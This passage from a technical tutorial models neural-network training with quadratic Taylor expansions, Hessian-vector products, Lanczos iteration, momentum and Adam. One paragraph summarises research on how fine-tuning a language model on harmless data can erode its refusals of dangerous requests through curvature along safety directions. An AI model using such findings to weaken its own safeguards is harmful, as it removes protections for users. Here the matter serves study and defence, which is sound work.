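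Truncation is safe, then, only when ηtλ is small for every mode in which the gradient has a noticeable component. A small learning rate is not enough, since t multiplies it. Nor is it enough that most modes are flat, because the first gradient tends to lie mainly in the steep ones. If the sharpness is near 2/η, the steepest mode has ηtλ = 2t, and the two-term formula breaks down at the second step. (The vectors Hg₀, H²g₀ and so on are still useful for computing the exact power, as the next section explains.)

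### Learning rates that change

Richardson's varying step sizes turned the power in the weight formula into a product, and the same happens to the gradient. With learning rates η₀, η₁, …, ηₜ₋₁, the slope in a mode after t steps is

c · (1 − η₀λ)(1 − η₁λ) ⋯ (1 − ηₜ₋₁λ)

Suppose the example runs for five steps at a learning rate of 0.15 and then five at 0.05. The middle slope falls to 0.85⁵ × 0.95⁵ = 0.343. Ten steps at 0.1 would give 0.349, which is close because the learning rates add up to the same total, 1. When ηλ is small, the product of the factors 1 − ηₖλ is approximately exp(−λ Σηₖ), which depends only on that total. In steep modes ηλ is not small, and the result also depends strongly on the individual rates.

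*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) starts from a quadratic loss to model the effect of the learning-rate schedule. Its predictions closely match the loss curves of Transformers trained on the image dataset CIFAR-5M across several schedules, model sizes and training lengths.

Each factor is zero at λ = 1/η, so one step can eliminate one mode completely. In the three-mode example, steps at 0.1, 1 and 100 reach the minimum exactly:

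(10, 1, 0.01) → (0, 0.9, 0.00999) → (0, 0, 0.0099) → (0, 0, 0)

Two of these three steps are far above the limit of 0.2 for a constant learning rate. They do no harm because the earlier steps have already removed the modes that they would amplify. In exact arithmetic, taking the steps in reverse order ends at the same point, but the slope in the steepest mode goes from 10 to −9,990 and then to 89,910 along the way. The method is also sensitive to small errors in the curvature. If the steepest curvature is actually 10.1 instead of 10, the first step leaves a slope of −0.1 in that mode, and the other two amplify it to about −930.

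*Acceleration via Fractal Learning Rate Schedules* (Agarwal, Goel and Zhang, 2021) studies a practical version that requires only bounds on the smallest and largest curvature. Its learning rates are the ones that Chebyshev's polynomials give for Richardson's problem. When the curvatures differ widely, nearly half of these rates exceed 2/λ_max. For curvatures between 0.01 and 10, the paper's formula gives 84 steps to reduce every slope to one per cent of its starting value, compared with about 2,300 for the best constant learning rate. Small errors along the way can blow up if the steps are badly ordered, but the paper proves that an order that interleaves large and small steps keeps this growth bounded. In its experiments, training deep networks with some locally unstable steps also converged.

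### The gradient of a second loss

Training on one loss changes the gradient of every other loss that depends on the same weights. Let A be the loss that gradient descent minimises and B a second loss, for example the same network's error on another task. Both have their own gradient and Hessian at θ₀. Expanding B's gradient around θ₀ gives

g_B(θₜ) = g_B(θ₀) + H_B(θₜ − θ₀)

where the displacement comes from A alone, through the weight formula with g_A and H_A. After one step it is −ηg_A, so B's gradient has changed by −ηH_Bg_A. The loss on B changes by

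g_Bᵀd + ½dᵀH_Bd

with d = θₜ − θ₀. For one step this is −η g_Aᵀg_B + ½η² g_AᵀH_Bg_A.

The first term gives the initial effect of training on A, which helps B if the two gradients have a positive inner product and harms B if the inner product is negative. The second term is harmful whenever B curves upwards along the displacement, and it grows with the square of the distance. So training on A can help B for a while and then harm it.

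Comparing the gradients of two losses at step 0 can correctly predict how training on one affects the other for the first few steps, but not for the run as a whole. For example, take a single weight θ that starts at 0 and is trained on A = ½(θ − 3)² with learning rate η = 0.1, and let the second loss be B = 2(θ − 1)². The gradients of A and B at step 0 are −3 and −4, so a step on A also lowers B. By step 4, θ is 1.03 and B has fallen from 2 to almost zero. B's gradient is now positive while A's is still negative, so each further step on A raises B. At step 11, B is 2.24, which is higher than at the start, and it goes on rising towards 8.

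If the weights already minimise the loss on B, then g_B is zero and the first term disappears. Training on A then increases the loss on B unless the displacement lies in directions that are flat for B.

### Few-step meta-learning

*On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) uses the two-loss formula to explain how a network can learn to learn quickly. The aim is to find initial weights from which a few gradient steps on a small new task produce a good model. An earlier method, MAML, differentiates the loss after those steps with respect to the initial weights, which requires second derivatives. First-order MAML omits them. Reptile, the method the paper introduces, is even simpler. It trains on one task for k steps, moves the initial weights part of the way towards the result, and repeats with another task.

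It is not obvious that Reptile should work, because it looks almost the same as ordinary training on all the tasks at once. To see the difference, let A and B be two minibatches from the same task, used one after the other. To first order in η, the three methods follow these gradients:

| Method | Gradient for the initial weights |
|---|---|
| MAML | g_B − ηH_Bg_A − ηH_Ag_B |
| First-order MAML | g_B − ηH_Bg_A |
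| Reptile | g_A + g_B − ηH_Bg_A |

The term −ηH_Bg_A, which appears in all three, is the change in B's gradient caused by the step on A. Since A and B are random minibatches, H_Bg_A and H_Ag_B have the same average, and their sum is the gradient of the inner product g_Aᵀg_B. Descending along −ηH_Bg_A therefore increases this inner product on average. By the two-loss formula, a step on one minibatch then reduces the loss on the other by more. The remaining terms, g_A and g_B, lead to ordinary joint training.

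Reptile with k = 1 has no inner-product term and reduces to joint training. For larger k, the weight on the inner-product term relative to the ordinary gradient is 2(k − 1)η for MAML, (k − 1)η for first-order MAML and (k − 1)η/2 for Reptile. Nichol and colleagues warn that the expansion holds only when ηk is small, which is the truncation condition above without the curvature.

In their experiments the three methods performed similarly. On Mini-ImageNet, with five classes and five examples of each, Reptile reached 66.0 per cent accuracy, MAML 63.1 and first-order MAML 63.2. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, with twenty classes and one example of each, MAML reached 95.8 per cent and the other two 89.4. The expansion explains why all three can work, but it evidently doesn't predict which will be most accurate, since a fourfold difference in the weight on the inner-product term gave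 no consistent advantage.

A separate test fits the theory better because it used plain gradient steps at η = 0.003 and at most four minibatches, which keeps ηkλ below about 0.1 for curvatures up to 8. Joint training, which follows only the first gradient, worked badly. Two-step Reptile did noticeably worse than two-step first-order MAML, consistent with its smaller weight on the inner-product term. Every method improved with more minibatches.

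### Order effects in fine-tuning

The same second-order term determines whether it is better to train on A before B or after it. One step on A followed by one on B moves the weights by −ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_Bg_A. The opposite order ends with η²H_Ag_B instead, so the two end points differ by

η²(H_Bg_A − H_Ag_B)

The expression in brackets is the Lie bracket of the two gradient fields. In *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, Sweeney (2026) multiplies it by the gradient of a third, target loss to predict which order of training on the two datasets leaves the target loss lower. Sweeney tested this in 1,020 comparisons on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, training only a small part of the final layer. The prediction, made once at the start, was right in 93 per cent of cases after one step on each dataset, 89 per cent after 10, 82 per cent after 20 and 65 per cent after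 50. Guessing would be right in 50 per cent. With the optimiser AdamW in place of plain gradient steps, accuracy after 20 steps was 57 per cent.

This suggests that a low-order expansion stays accurate for tens of steps of language-model fine-tuning, with small learning rates and few trainable weights. The test also covers only the sign of an effect, which is easier to predict than its size.

### Forgetting

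Forgetting is the case in which the second loss is the loss on a task the network has already learned. If the gradient of this old loss is negligible, a displacement d raises the loss by about ½dᵀH_old d. *Sculpting Subspaces* (2025) derives from this approximation that fine-tuning should avoid the directions in which the old loss curves most sharply. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) proposes flattening the pretraining loss in advance, while acknowledging that the fine-tuning direction may not yet be known. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) uses the same quadratic form to compare fine-tuning with and without backpropagated gradients, for displacements short enough for the Taylor expansion to hold.

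Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, tested when the old gradient is negligible. Small networks learned one image-classification task and then another. At the end of the first task, Kwapong stored its gradient and the 20 modes of its Hessian with the largest eigenvalues, discarded the data, and used the two-loss formula to estimate the old gradient during the first 20 steps on the new task. Kwapong then used this estimate to compute the length of the Lie bracket, a score for ranking runs by how much they would forget after about 400 steps.

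When the network had learned the old task well and forgot it slowly, the score ranked 100 runs with a correlation of 0.70 to 0.81 on three datasets, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. A standard measure that weights each squared weight change by its importance to the old task reached 0.33 to 0.58. The method failed in two other situations:

- When forgetting was fast, the weights soon left the region that the stored modes described. On CIFAR-10 image features the correlation fell to 0.46, and storing 100 modes instead of 20 raised it only to 0.49. The expansion point was too far away, and more detail about the curvature there could not make up for that.
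- A small convolutional network reached only 78 per cent accuracy on the old task. Its old gradient was 94 per cent as long as the new task's, compared with 4 to 7 per cent in the well-trained networks. The slope term then caused 57 per cent of the damage over the first 20 steps, and the score's correlation with slow forgetting was −0.12.

The common assumption that g_old is zero is reasonable for a well-trained network but can fail completely for a half-trained one. Keeping the slope term requires storing one vector.

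Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, ask why fine-tuning a language model on harmless data can weaken its refusal of dangerous requests. They suppose that safety depends on a few steep directions and that the fine-tuning gradient g initially has no component along them. The second gradient is g − ηHg, where H is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, and Hg can have a component along a safety direction even though g has none. The displacement along that direction initially grows as t², so the damage, which is quadratic in the displacement, initially grows as t⁴. A forecast that repeated the first step would predict no damage.

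A two-weight example illustrates the effect. Let the fine-tuning Hessian have 1 on its diagonal and 0.2 off it, let g = (1, 0), and let the safety loss have curvature 100 along the second weight. At η = 0.01, the second weight has moved by 0.00085 after 10 steps and 0.0034 after 20. Doubling the number of steps therefore multiplies the damage to the safety loss by nearly sixteen, because the damage grows with the square of the movement.

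The experiments of Springer and colleagues support only part of this argument. They fine-tuned two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion weights, on seven datasets and calculated the quadratic damage from the resulting weight changes. When all the weights were trainable, this score separated harmful datasets from harmless ones with one exception. It did not clearly separate them for LoRA, a method that restricts each layer's weight change to a low-rank matrix. Calculating Hg required too much computation, so the gradient's change in direction and the fourth-power law that depends on it remain predictions.

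## Measuring curvature in a real network

The worked examples began with a short list of curvatures. For a real network, we only have a loss that we can evaluate and differentiate. With 150 million weights, the Hessian would take up 90 petabytes in single precision, or about half that if we use its symmetry. However, the formulas for the weights and the gradient only need H times a vector, which we can compute without forming H.

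### Hessian-vector products

Pearlmutter published the method in 1994. Choose a vector v, compute the gradient g(θ), and take the dot product g(θ)ᵀv. This is a single number that depends on the weights, so we can differentiate it again while holding v fixed:

∇(g(θ)ᵀv) = Hv

Entry i of the result is Σⱼ (∂gⱼ/∂θᵢ)vⱼ, which is row i of H times v. For example, the function x²y has gradient (2xy, x²). With v = (1, 2) the dot product is 2xy + 2x², and its gradient is (2y + 4x, 2x). Multiplying v by the full Hessian gives the same vector.

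Cai and colleagues counted the matrix multiplications in a Hessian-vector product for a linear layer. The forward pass takes one, the backward pass takes two, and the second differentiation adds six. A Hessian-vector product therefore takes about three times as much computation as a gradient. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports about five seconds per product on an Apple Silicon CPU, using 128 images.

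Large language models add a practical problem. As Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, point out, fast attention routines such as Flash Attention typically have no second derivatives. One solution is to switch to the plain attention routine for the measurement, as *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) does. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, instead take the difference between two ordinary gradients:

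Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ − εv)] / 2ε

This also suits models that are split across many GPUs, because each GPU shifts only its own share of the weights. On a model with 32 billion weights, one product over a batch of 80 took 22 seconds on eight GPUs. If the step ε is too large, higher derivatives distort the result, and if it is too small, the two gradients are nearly equal and rounding error dominates their difference. Granziol and Juarev estimate that the best ε in single precision is between 10⁻³ and 10⁻². In their tests on a model with 160 million weights, however, the large eigenvalues stood out clearly only for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so trying several values is worthwhile.

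We can compute products with the Gauss-Newton matrix G in a similar way. G averages JᵀCJ over the examples, so we compute the change in outputs Jv, multiply it by C, and backpropagate the result.

### Applying I − ηH step by step

The simplest way to forecast training is to apply the gradient recursion from the previous section, gₜ₊₁ = gₜ − ηHgₜ, one step at a time. Each step takes one Hessian-vector product. The method needs no eigenvalues, stores only a few vectors, and allows a different learning rate at every step.

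Each predicted step requires two or three gradient computations, while a real step of gradient descent on the same data requires one. A single forecast made this way therefore takes longer than the run it predicts, and is mainly useful for testing the quadratic approximation.

We can save work by reusing the vectors g₀, Hg₀, H²g₀ and so on, because they do not depend on η and the predicted gradient for any learning rate is a linear combination of them. But these vectors soon point almost entirely along the steepest mode, and rounding error destroys their information about the other modes. Lanczos iteration, described below, avoids this by making each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones.

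### Power iteration for the sharpness

Power iteration estimates the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian H. It starts with a random unit vector v, then repeatedly replaces v with Hv and rescales it to length 1. Each product multiplies the component of v along a mode by that mode's eigenvalue, so the mode with the largest eigenvalue comes to dominate v. The curvature along v, vᵀHv, then approaches that eigenvalue. With curvatures of 10, 1 and 0.01 and equal starting components, the estimate is 3.67 before the first product, 9.91 after it and 9.9991 after the second.

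Power iteration converges more slowly when the largest eigenvalues are close together. If the second is 99 per cent of the first, its component shrinks by only one per cent relative to the first with each Hessian-vector product, and the method can need hundreds of products. Power iteration also finds the eigenvalue that is largest in absolute value, which may be negative. In that case, we can find the sharpness by running it on H + cI with a large enough c and subtracting c from the result.

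Kalra and colleagues use a cheaper estimate that needs no products with H. They take the direction of the next training update and search for the smallest learning rate at which a step in that direction would raise the loss. This takes five or six evaluations of the loss. Their estimate, the critical sharpness, is 2 divided by that learning rate. On a quadratic, a gradient step changes the loss by −η‖g‖² + ½η²gᵀHg, so the critical sharpness is

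gᵀHg/‖g‖² = Σᵢ cᵢ²λᵢ / Σᵢ cᵢ²

where cᵢ is the slope along mode i. This is an average of the curvatures, weighted by the squared slopes, so it can never exceed the sharpness but can fall far below it. In the three-mode example it is 9.91 at the start and 1.02 after ten steps at η = 0.15, although the sharpness is still 10. When Kalra and colleagues trained small networks with full-batch updates, the sharpness rose gradually, while the critical sharpness stayed nearly constant at first and then jumped. It shows whether the next step will raise the loss, but a low value does not prove that a long run will be stable.

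### Lanczos iteration

Lanczos iteration finds many eigenvalues at once. For a forecast, we start it at the gradient, with q₁ = g₀/‖g₀‖, and repeat four operations for j = 1, 2, …, k:

1. Compute z = Hqⱼ.
2. Record αⱼ = qⱼᵀz, the curvature along qⱼ.
3. Subtract αⱼqⱼ from z and, after the first round, also βⱼ₋₁qⱼ₋₁.
4. Record the length of what is left, βⱼ = ‖z‖, and set qⱼ₊₁ = z/βⱼ.

The two subtractions make z perpendicular to all the earlier vectors, not just the last two. Because H is symmetric, the component of Hqⱼ along an earlier vector qᵢ equals the component of Hqᵢ along qⱼ. Hqᵢ is a combination of q₁ to qᵢ₊₁, so that component is zero whenever i + 1 is less than j.

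The result is a small k × k matrix T, with the α's on its diagonal, the β's next to the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An ordinary computer can quickly find its eigenvalues ϑ₁, …, ϑₖ, known as Ritz values. Each Ritz value has a weight ωᵢ, the square of the first entry of the corresponding unit eigenvector of T. The calculation uses only the eigenvectors of T, which have k entries each, so it involves no eigenvector of H.

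Each weight estimates the share of the squared gradient that lies in the modes near that Ritz value. Inserting the estimates into the loss formula from the derivation of the weights gives

L(θₜ) ≈ L(θ₀) − ‖g₀‖² Σᵢ ωᵢ · (1 − (1 − ηϑᵢ)²ᵗ)/(2ϑᵢ)

On the quadratic approximation, this is exact for the first k steps in exact arithmetic. Chen (2024), in *The Lanczos algorithm for matrix functions*, proves that the Ritz values and weights reproduce the gradient-weighted average of every polynomial in λ of degree below 2k. The fraction in the formula is a polynomial of degree 2t − 1, so the result applies when t is at most k. The same k products therefore give the predicted loss curve for every constant learning rate, whereas the recursion has to be rerun for each one.

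In the three-mode example, two products give the Ritz values 10.0000 and 0.9999, with weights of 99.01 and 0.99 per cent. The forecast stays close to the true loss for dozens of steps, then levels off at 0.0049 instead of falling to zero. The shallow mode holds only a millionth of the squared gradient at the start, and two Ritz values are not enough to separate it from the middle mode. A third product makes the forecast exact for all later steps.

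If we start from a random vector instead, each mode receives the same weight on average, so we can use the weight on each Ritz value to estimate how many eigenvalues lie near it. This method is called stochastic Lanczos quadrature, and Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) explain it for machine-learning researchers in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*.

Rounding errors gradually make the vectors less orthogonal, and T can then contain several copies of one eigenvalue. Chen argues that Lanczos iteration still works well for many uses. Meterez and colleagues, who wanted very small eigenvalues as well as large ones, found that the basic procedure lost accuracy after about 100 products at every numerical precision they tried. They stored all the vectors and orthogonalized each new one against all the earlier ones twice. The stored vectors also let them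 reconstruct approximate eigenvectors and see which layers these lie in.

### Choosing H or G

The Taylor expansion uses H, so a forecast of a few steps should use H if possible. Longer forecasts are safer with G, which has no negative eigenvalues and which Meterez and colleagues used. Lanczos iteration is also more accurate with G for a given number of matrix-vector products. With H, it has to find the extreme eigenvalues at both ends of the spectrum before it can resolve the small ones in between, and Meterez and colleagues estimate that this halves the effective number of products.

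Keeping only the Hessian's block for each layer would take less computation, but the result is too inaccurate because it ignores the interactions between layers. Granziol and Juarev multiplied the full Hessian and the block version by a random vector on a language model with 600 million weights. The block version's error was 94 per cent as large as the correct product. On a model trained for code, the two products were almost perpendicular on average.

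### Choosing the data

Each product averages over a sample of text, which usually doesn't need to be large. *WinQ* (2026), a method for training language models at low numerical precision, used 200,000 tokens. Meterez and colleagues found no significant difference between using 10 million and 100 million tokens, even for the small eigenvalues, though they tested this only for G.

The smallest eigenvalue of H is much more sensitive to the sample. Suppose that one mini-batch has a Hessian with 1 and −1 on the diagonal, and another has −1 and 1. Each has a smallest eigenvalue of −1, but their average is zero everywhere and has no negative curvature at all. In general, let u be the unit eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue of the full Hessian H. For any mini-batch Hessian H_B,

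λ_min(H_B) ≤ uᵀH_Bu

because the smallest eigenvalue is the lowest curvature in any direction. Averaged over batches, the right-hand side is uᵀHu = λ_min(H). The mini-batch estimate is therefore too low on average, as Cai and colleagues show with Jensen's inequality. The same argument makes the estimate of the largest eigenvalue too high. In their measurements on ten mini-batches, however, the largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector barely changed, while the eigenvectors for the smallest were nearly perpendicular to one another.

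They use a form of power iteration that draws a fresh mini-batch for every Hessian-vector product. The vector then follows the full Hessian on average, and noise specific to one batch does not build up. They add a multiple λ of the identity matrix to the Hessian and check whether the vector grows. If it does, λ is too small to cancel the most negative eigenvalue, and they repeat the test with a larger λ until they find the threshold.

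The bias may also have affected results for the largest model measured so far. Granziol and Juarev applied ten Lanczos steps to OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion weights and found very large negative eigenvalues. They interpret these as a sign that the model has not memorised the text. But they used sequences of only 64 tokens and lacked the resources to vary the amount of data, so the size of these eigenvalues could be partly due to the small sample.

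### The spectrum of a 150-million-weight language model

Meterez and colleagues made the most detailed measurements to date. They trained a language model on 3 billion tokens of web text with the optimiser Adam, using batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences, and ran 1,200 Lanczos steps at checkpoints 10, 50 and 100 per cent of the way through training. As a rule of thumb, k steps resolve eigenvalues down to 1/k² of the largest, so 1,200 steps resolve eigenvalues about 1.5 million times smaller than the largest. The procedure also accurately recovered several artificial spectra whose eigenvalues were known.

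The model has 168 million weights including its embedding layers, so 1,200 stored vectors took up about 750 GB, divided among 16 H100 GPUs. Each product used 10 million tokens, so one run of 1,200 products processed 12 billion tokens, four times as many as the training run.

They measured both H and G, each with and without Adam's preconditioner, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight. The next section explains why the rescaled matrix governs training with Adam. The results fall into three parts:

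- **Head.** At batch sizes 1 and 64, the spectrum has a distinct group of large eigenvalues, about as many as the 8,192 tokens in the vocabulary. Their eigenvectors lie mostly in the unembedding layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. Image classifiers show a similar pattern, with about one large eigenvalue per class. The group disappears at batch size 1,024, probably because Adam's rescaling cancels it when the gradients contain little noise.
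- **Tail.** Beyond the head, the eigenvalues follow a power law. The i-th largest is proportional to i^−0.96 for G and to i^−0.65 for H. For G especially, the tail has the same shape at every batch size, with or without the preconditioner. Its eigenvectors are spread over all types of layer, roughly in proportion to their numbers of weights.
- **Negative eigenvalues.** H has negative eigenvalues with and without the preconditioner. With it, they are as large as the positive ones at batch size 64 and much larger at 1,024. Their eigenvectors lie almost entirely in the weights that feed the hidden neurons of each feed-forward block. Meterez and colleagues suspect neurons that are almost never active, because Adam divides by the typical size of past gradients, which is close to zero for such neurons.

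The architecture can also contribute to a head. In *Depth, Not Data*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) proved that networks without nonlinearities develop two groups of non-zero eigenvalues even when the data are perfectly balanced. The ratio between the eigenvalues in the two groups grows in proportion to the number of layers.

The negative eigenvalues conflict with the findings of Cai and colleagues, whose most negative eigenvalue after the learning-rate warm-up was at most a tenth the size of the largest positive one. Differences in method could explain this. Cai and colleagues used weight decay, which raises every eigenvalue of the matrix they measured, and they removed text containing rare tokens, which distort Adam's rescaling. They also started power iteration from the optimiser's momentum, an average of recent gradients. A nearly inactive neuron contributes almost nothing to that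 average, so 50 to 100 matrix-vector products may be too few to find a negative mode in that neuron's weights.

### Many slow modes and no single timescale

A mode with curvature λ takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to shrink by a factor of e if ηλ is small. If the largest eigenvalue is near 2/η, a mode with a curvature 1.5 million times smaller needs about 750,000 steps, while the whole training run at batch size 1,024 took about 2,900. The eigenvalues follow a power law, with modes decaying at every rate between these extremes, so no typical decay rate describes them all.

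To find out which modes matter for the loss, Meterez and colleagues also ran Lanczos with the gradient as the starting vector. On a quadratic, the loss that training can still remove from mode i is cᵢ²/(2λᵢ). They found that at the end of training this quantity falls only slowly with i, as i^−β, with the exponents below. The last two rows are calculated from the exponents.

| | G | H |
|---|---|---|
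| Decay exponent of the curvature | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Decay exponent β of the removable loss per mode | 0.1–0.2 | 0.3–0.6 |
| Growth in the number of converged modes when the number of steps grows tenfold | 11-fold | 35-fold |
| Removable loss in modes 10ⁿ⁺¹ to 10ⁿ⁺², relative to modes 10ⁿ to 10ⁿ⁺¹ | 6–8 times | 2.5–5 times |

Each flat mode holds less removable loss than a steep one, but there are so many more flat modes that together they hold most of it. Much theoretical work assumes that β exceeds 1, in which case the steepest modes would hold most of the removable loss. The values of β are less certain than the curvature exponents, because estimating them requires differentiating a measured curve, which amplifies noise. The estimates use a smoothed version of the curve and cover only the part of the tail that the measurements could resolve.

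For G, these exponents imply that the predicted improvement from the tail grows roughly as t^0.9, as long as the quadratic approximation holds. The predicted loss therefore drops quickly while the steep modes converge, then declines almost linearly. An exponential fitted to the first few steps would level off far too early, and so would a forecast that kept only the few thousand steepest modes, even if it measured them accurately. A Lanczos run started at the gradient avoids that error because each of its small Ritz values represents a large group of flat modes, including their share of the gradient.

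## Extending the derivation to momentum, Adam and minibatch noise

The closed form so far describes plain gradient descent on the full loss. Language models are usually trained with Adam, which adds momentum and a preconditioner, and each step uses a new batch of text. On a quadratic, the weights still have an exact formula with momentum and a fixed preconditioner. Batch noise makes each run different, so the formulas then describe the mean and spread over many runs.

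### Momentum

Momentum keeps a running sum z of past gradients, shrinks it by a factor β at each step, and moves the weights along it:

zₜ₊₁ = βzₜ + ∇L(θₜ)

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηzₜ₊₁

With β = 0 this is gradient descent, and a typical value is 0.9. The modes of a quadratic still evolve separately, but each one now needs two numbers, its offset x from the stationary point and the component y of z along it. The slope at offset x is λx, so

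yₜ₊₁ = βyₜ + λxₜ

xₜ₊₁ = −ηβyₜ + (1 − ηλ)xₜ

A two-by-two matrix, with rows (β, λ) and (−ηβ, 1 − ηλ), therefore takes the place of the step factor. Its eigenvalues σ₁ and σ₂ are the solutions of

σ² − (1 + β − ηλ)σ + β = 0

If z is zero at the start, the offset after t steps is

xₜ = x₀ · [(1 − ηλ − σ₂)σ₁ᵗ − (1 − ηλ − σ₁)σ₂ᵗ] / (σ₁ − σ₂)

The slope follows the same formula. At a mid-run checkpoint, z is not zero, so we also need the optimiser's saved momentum to forecast from there, and we apply the matrix to the pair (y, x) instead.

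The two eigenvalues always multiply to β. The table shows how they depend on ηλ, with the corresponding curvatures for η = 0.15 and β = 0.9.

| ηλ | Eigenvalues | Behaviour of the mode | Curvature λ in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | one above 1 | smooth growth | below 0 |
| 0 to (1 − √β)² | real and positive | smooth decay | 0 to 0.0176 |
| (1 − √β)² to (1 + √β)² | complex, of size √β | oscillation, shrinking | 0.0176 to 25.32 |
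| (1 + √β)² to 2 + 2β | real, between −1 and 0 | sign change at every step, shrinking | 25.32 to 25.33 |
| above 2 + 2β | one below −1 | sign change at every step, growing | above 25.33 |

Setting σ = −1 in the quadratic equation gives the stability limit, λ < (2 + 2β)/η. In the example, momentum raises the limit from 13.3 to 25.3. In the oscillating regime, the mode shrinks by a factor of √β per step on average, regardless of its curvature or the learning rate. (A footnote in *Why Momentum Really Works* mistakenly gives 2√β.) A 2023 post on ICLR Blogposts calls the settings that put every mode in this regime the "robust region", because a small change in the learning rate then leaves the convergence rate unchanged.

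In the three-mode example, with curvatures 10, 1 and 0.01, the steep and middle modes oscillate and shrink by a factor of 0.949 per step. The steep mode takes about 90 steps to settle within 0.01 of its minimum, compared with 7 for plain gradient descent. The shallow mode takes 267 steps instead of 3,068.

Momentum speeds up the shallow mode because z builds up when successive gradients have the same sign. On a constant slope, z grows to 1/(1 − β) times the slope, and the weights move as if the learning rate were η/(1 − β), which is 1.5 here. Grosse (2022), in *Lecture 9*, calls this the effective learning rate. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 1.5 would diverge for any curvature above 1.33, so momentum gives the same speed in flat directions with a stability limit 19 times higher.

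Momentum also speeds up growth along negative curvature. The example's fourth mode, with curvature −0.1, grows by 8.7 per cent per step instead of 1.5, and doubles every 8 steps instead of every 47.

If we know the smallest and largest curvature, we can choose the η and β that make the slowest mode as fast as possible:

η = (2/(√λ_min + √λ_max))²

β = ((√λ_max − √λ_min)/(√λ_max + √λ_min))²

For the three modes, the best learning rate with momentum is 0.376 and the best momentum coefficient is 0.881. With these values, every mode eventually shrinks by a factor of about 0.939 per step. Without momentum, the best constant learning rate gives a factor of 0.998 for the slowest mode.

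Cai and colleagues multiply the gradient by 1 − β in momentum, as Adam does. This is equivalent to momentum without that factor at a learning rate of (1 − β)η, so the stability limit becomes (2 + 2β)/((1 − β)η). At β = 0.9 the limit is 38/η, and confusing the two conventions makes the learning rate wrong by a factor of ten.

### Nesterov momentum

Nesterov's version of momentum evaluates the gradient at θₜ − ηβzₜ, the point that the weights would reach if they only continued their previous motion. The equation for the eigenvalues becomes

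σ² − (1 + β)(1 − ηλ)σ + β(1 − ηλ) = 0

and setting σ = −1 gives the limit λ < (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η). For η = 0.15 and β = 0.9 this is 9.05, lower even than the limit for plain gradient descent.

At the curvature limit, the weight jumps between a and −a. When it arrives at a, it has just moved by 2a, so the look-ahead point in Nesterov's momentum is a + 2βa. The gradient there is 1 + 2β times the gradient at a, so the curvature limit is divided by the same factor. The example's steepest mode, with curvature 10, converges with ordinary momentum but grows by a factor of 1.30 per step with Nesterov's.

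The look-ahead helps in less steep modes. The middle mode, with curvature 1, shrinks by a factor of √(β(1 − ηλ)) = 0.875 per step instead of 0.949. Grosse notes that Nesterov momentum damps fast oscillations and suggests that this matters most on losses that are not quadratic.

### Adam with a frozen preconditioner

Adam keeps a running average ν of each weight's squared gradient and divides the momentum by √ν + ε, where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. These divisors form the diagonal matrix P, the preconditioner. Suppose that P stays fixed, and leave out momentum for the moment. A step on the quadratic is then

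θₜ₊₁ − θ* = (I − ηP⁻¹H)(θₜ − θ*)

The matrix P⁻¹H is not symmetric, so the earlier derivation does not apply to it directly. We can fix this by rescaling the weights to φ = P^(1/2)θ. The gradient with respect to φ is P^(−1/2)∇L, the Hessian is

A = P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2)

and the preconditioned step is plain gradient descent on φ. A is symmetric and has the same eigenvalues as P⁻¹H, so every formula holds with A in place of H and P^(−1/2)g₀ in place of g₀. Multiplying the predicted displacement of φ by P^(−1/2) gives the displacement of the weights. Lanczos iteration also works on A, with two extra entry-by-entry multiplications per step.

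We can add momentum back by putting the eigenvalues of A into the two-by-two matrix. With Adam's convention and β₁ = 0.9, the iteration is stable only if the largest eigenvalue of A is below 38/η. AdamW also shrinks the weights by a fraction ηw at each step, where w is the weight decay. Without momentum, this adds w to every eigenvalue of A and wPθ₀ to the starting gradient. With momentum, the result is slightly different because weight decay acts on the weights without passing through z.

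In the valley 0.1x₁² + 2x₂², the gradient at (−5, −2) is (−1, −8). If ν holds the squares of these components, P has 1 and 8 on its diagonal. The rescaling then changes the curvatures from 0.2 and 4 to 0.2 and 0.5, which reduces their ratio from 20 to 2.5.

The forecast freezes P, but Adam keeps updating ν. When the weights in the valley are halfway to the minimum, the gradient is half as large. Once ν has caught up, P has halved too, and the curvatures in A have doubled to 0.4 and 1, while the forecast still uses 0.2 and 0.5. The average ν covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β₂) steps, where β₂ is the factor that multiplies its old value at each step. That is 1,000 steps for β₂ = 0.999, but only 20 for the 0.95 that Cai and colleagues used.

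Freezing P also stops a gradient from affecting its own divisor. Normally, an unusually large gradient raises ν in the same step, which limits the size of the update. Without that limit, weights that rarely receive a gradient can make the forecast diverge. Meterez and colleagues froze P only when they tested stability. When they forecast the loss, they kept updating ν as Adam ran on the quadratic, which is more faithful but has no closed form.

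### Additive gradient noise

A minibatch gives an estimate of the gradient. In the simplest model, the estimate along a mode is λx + ξ, where ξ is random noise with mean zero and variance c, independent at each step. (Earlier sections used c for a slope.) Plain gradient descent then gives

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)xₜ − ηξₜ

The noise averages to zero, so the mean offset is (1 − ηλ)ᵗx₀, exactly the noiseless formula. For the variance V, the contraction multiplies the existing spread by (1 − ηλ)², and the new noise adds η²c:

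Vₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)²Vₜ + η²c

If the step factor is between −1 and 1, V settles where the two effects balance. Setting Vₜ₊₁ = Vₜ and using 1 − (1 − ηλ)² = ηλ(2 − ηλ),

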